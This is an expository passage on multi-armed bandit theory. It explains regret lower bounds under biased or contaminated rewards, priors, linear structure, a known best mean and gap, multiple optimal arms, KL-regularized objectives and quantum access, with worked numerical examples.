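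More data can't correct an error in recording the rewards. Suppose the shop's tracking software shifts a page's recorded purchase rate by an unknown amount, up to b = 0.02 in either direction. A true rate of 48% with a shift of +0.02 and a true rate of 52% with a shift of −0.02 both give a recorded rate of 50%. The data have the same distribution in both cases, so the divergence is zero at every sample size, and any estimate is at least 2 percentage points from one of the two true rates.

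For Gaussian rewards, the minimax squared error is exactly b² + σ²/n, and the sample mean attains it. To prove the matching lower bound, we put a normal prior on the recorded mean, let the prior's variance grow, and choose between a shift of +b and −b by a coin toss. With σ = 0.5 and b = 0.02, the typical error (the square root of the minimax squared error) is 0.054 for 100 visitors, 0.021 for 10,000 and 0.020 for a million.

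The effect on decisions depends on whether the pages share the bias. A shift common to both pages cancels when the shop compares them. If each page has its own shift, two pages with the same recorded rate can have true rates that differ by 2b, and either page could be the better one. Any learner has regret of at least bT in one of these two cases, which means losing at least 20 sales per 1,000 visitors for as long as it runs. Checking some purchases against bank records would help more than any number of extra visitors.

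Hammouda and colleagues review results for data in which a few records can be wrong in any way, modelled as a share ε of the rewards coming from an arbitrary distribution. If ε and an upper limit σ on the standard deviation of the correct rewards are known, there are confidence intervals whose length scales as σ√ε. With 1% bad records, that is about 0.1σ, similar to the standard error from 100 correct rewards. If ε is unknown, the interval's length must be at least of order σ/√(log n), where n is the number of rewards, even when the correct rewards are Gaussian and every record happens to be correct. For a million rewards, 1/√(log n) is still 0.27.

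### Priors and shared structure

Stronger assumptions remove instances that the proofs rely on, or give them less weight. Suppose the shop has tested many pages before, and their rates were roughly normal with mean 50% and standard deviation τ = 5 percentage points. If a new page comes from the same population, its posterior variance after n visitors is the Bayes risk from the one-arm proof, 1/(1/τ² + n/σ²). With σ = 0.5 and 100 visitors, this is 1/(400 + 400) = 0.00125, so the typical error is 3.5 percentage points, compared with 5 without the prior. The prior reduces the error as much as σ²/τ² = 100 extra visitors would, so with 10,000 visitors it reduces the error by only about half a percent. Before the page has any visitors, the typical error is 5 points with the prior, but the estimate could be wrong by as much as 50 points without it.

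The exact one-arm bound relies on letting τ grow without limit, which a fixed prior prevents. The prior reduces error on average over pages drawn from it, but not for every page. For an unusually good page with a true rate of 65%, the posterior mean after 100 visitors averages only 57.5%, and its typical error is about 8 points. A learner with many arms but no prior can get some of the same benefit from the James–Stein estimator.

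Linear structure can shrink the unavoidable error. Suppose each arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of p known features, with the same unknown weights for every arm. The proofs for unrelated arms change one arm's mean and leave the rest alone. With shared weights, changing one arm's mean usually changes other arms' means too, so their rewards also provide evidence about the change. If N rewards are spread evenly over K unrelated arms, the average squared error of the estimated means is Kσ²/N. With shared weights, a least-squares fit reduces this to pσ²/N.

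In cumulative regret, p also replaces K. According to the known bounds compared in Liu, Li and Lui (2026), *Quantum Multi-Armed Bandits and Linear Bandits*, the best guarantee for K linear arms is of order √(pT log K), and the lower bound is of order √(pT). With 10,000 arms, 10 features and a million rounds, the guarantee is about 9,600 and the lower bound about 3,200 before constants, compared with 100,000 for unrelated arms. The lower bound holds because linear arms include the case of p unrelated arms, each with its own feature. If the learner can choose from a general, possibly infinite, set of feature vectors, the rate is p√T up to a logarithm.

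Combining assumptions requires care. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2025) reports that researchers had misread earlier lower bounds and declared important problems solved too soon. A slightly wrong linear model also introduces the kind of bias described above, which more data from the same arms won't remove.

### Knowing the best mean and the gap

Under the Lai–Robbins bound, regret grows at least like log T because a learner must keep checking whether a neglected arm is the best. Some prior knowledge makes those checks unnecessary. *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet, 2013) studies two arms with σ = 1 and a learner who knows that the better arm has mean 0 and the other has mean −D, but not which arm is which.

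Their rule pulls the arm with the higher sample mean if that mean is above −D/2, and otherwise pulls both arms once. After t pulls of the worse arm, its sample mean is above −D/2 with probability at most e^(−tD²/8). These probabilities sum to at most 8/D² over all t. The same bound holds for the probabilities that the best arm's sample mean falls below −D/2. Including the first pull, the regret is therefore at most D + 16/D, however long the learner plays.

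At D = 0.5, this limit is 32.5. The Lai–Robbins expression, (2/D) log T, is 55 after a million rounds and 111 after 10¹², and keeps growing. Its proof uses an alternative in which the worse arm's mean is raised above the best arm's. This changes the best mean, so a learner who knows the best mean can rule it out. The only alternative left is that the two arms are swapped. The arm the learner has been pulling would then have mean −D instead of 0, and the learner would find this out by continuing to pull it.

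Knowing only one of the two numbers is much less useful:

| What the learner knows | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| Best mean and gap | Between about 1/(4D) and D + 16/D |
| Gap only | At least log(TD²/2)/(4D) |
| Best mean only | At least log(T/139)/(2D), for some gap D up to 1 |

The 1/(4D) bound in the first row applies to small gaps D once T is well above 1/D². The theorem is stated for every T, but the bound can't hold at T = 1 when D is small, because the regret after one round is at most D.

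In the second row, one arm always gives reward 0 and the other has mean D or −D. Only pulls of the uncertain arm give information, so the learner has to keep pulling it, which adds regret if its mean is −D. In the third row, the learner knows that the best mean is 0. Pulling arm 1 is optimal if its mean is 0, but its mean could also be slightly below 0, with arm 2 the best. The proof averages over many possible sizes of that shortfall. Lai and Robbins had already shown in 1984 that knowing the best mean can keep regret bounded on each instance. The 2013 result is compatible with theirs because the hard gap in the third row depends on T, but it implies that the bound on regret must grow faster than 1/D as the gap D shrinks.

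### Several best arms, penalties and quantum access

*Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) studies problems with more than one right answer, such as code generation and recommendation, where A of the K arms tie for best. When A is at most K/4, the worst-case regret over T rounds is of order √(KT/A), up to logarithms. With 1,000 arms and a million rounds, going from one best arm to 100 reduces √(KT/A) from about 32,000 to 3,200. The learner can pick a random subset of somewhat more than K/A arms, which almost certainly includes a best arm, and ignore the others.

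In the √(KT) proof, the second instance raised the expected reward of one neglected arm. When A arms are tied for best, it has to raise a group of A arms, and even the most neglected group gets about TA/K pulls. The learner therefore has more evidence about the change, so the proof must use a smaller gap. When A is above K/2, the proof fails because any two instances share a best arm, and a learner who always pulls that arm loses nothing in either. Ji and colleagues instead consider every possible placement of the K − A bad arms and compare each with an instance where all arms are equal. For A above K/4, this gives a lower bound of order √T × (K − A)/K, which is 10 for a million pulls and 990 best arms out of 1,000. A learner needs to know A roughly to get close to the best possible regret. If its rule is nearly optimal for 100 best arms but there are only four, its regret is about five times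 the best possible, ignoring logarithms.

A penalty in the learner's objective can change how much it loses from a mistake. In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the learner maximizes its expected reward minus KL(π‖π₀)/η, where π₀ is a fixed reference policy and a small η means a strong penalty. One motivation for this setup is the fine-tuning of large language models. The best policy under this objective pulls each arm a with probability proportional to π₀(a)e^(ημₐ), where μₐ is the arm's mean reward, so the policy changes smoothly with the means.

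With two arms whose mean rewards differ by 0.1, a uniform π₀ and η = 1, the policy that maximises the penalised objective pulls the better arm only 52.5% of the time. A learner that pulls both arms equally loses 0.00125 per round under this objective, compared with 0.05 in ordinary reward. In general, a small error of size D in an estimated mean increases the loss per round by about ηD² instead of D. After t rounds the squared errors are of order K/t, and summing η times this over T rounds gives regret of order ηK log T.

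Ji and colleagues prove a lower bound of order ηK log(T/(η²K)) when η is below √(T/K), and their algorithm matches it to within about a factor of log T. When η is larger, the penalty has little effect and the rate returns to √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. With 10 arms and a million rounds, the rate changes at an η of about 316. Low regret under a strong penalty doesn't imply low ordinary regret, because even the best penalised policy often pulls worse arms.

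Quantum access lets the learner tell bandit instances apart faster. In Liu and colleagues' model, each arm has a quantum circuit that encodes its reward distribution, and in each round the learner can run one arm's circuit or its inverse once. Estimating a mean to within ε then takes about 1/ε uses of the circuit instead of 1/ε² ordinary rewards. The argument for the √(KT) bound balances evidence against regret at the slower rate, so it no longer applies. The Lai–Robbins argument also fails, because a fixed number of uses can distinguish two known circuits without error, so greater certainty doesn't require more uses.

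Liu and colleagues recover a lower bound by giving the neglected arm a range of possible means. In their hard instances, one arm has mean 1/2 and the others have mean 5/12, except that one of the others may have any mean between 7/12 and 2/3. After q uses of that arm's circuit, the probability of any answer is a trigonometric polynomial of degree at most 2q in an angle that represents the mean. Such a polynomial can't be large at 5/12 and below δ throughout the range unless q is at least of order log(1/δ). A learner with low regret needs a small δ for each arm, so its worst-case regret is at least of order K log(1 + T/K). An algorithm in the same paper attains this rate. For 10 arms and a million rounds, K log(1 + T/K) is about 115, while √(KT) is about 3,162. The improvement depends on running the circuits in quantum superposition. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 result that the quantum advantage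 disappears when the learner has no such access to the randomness in the rewards.
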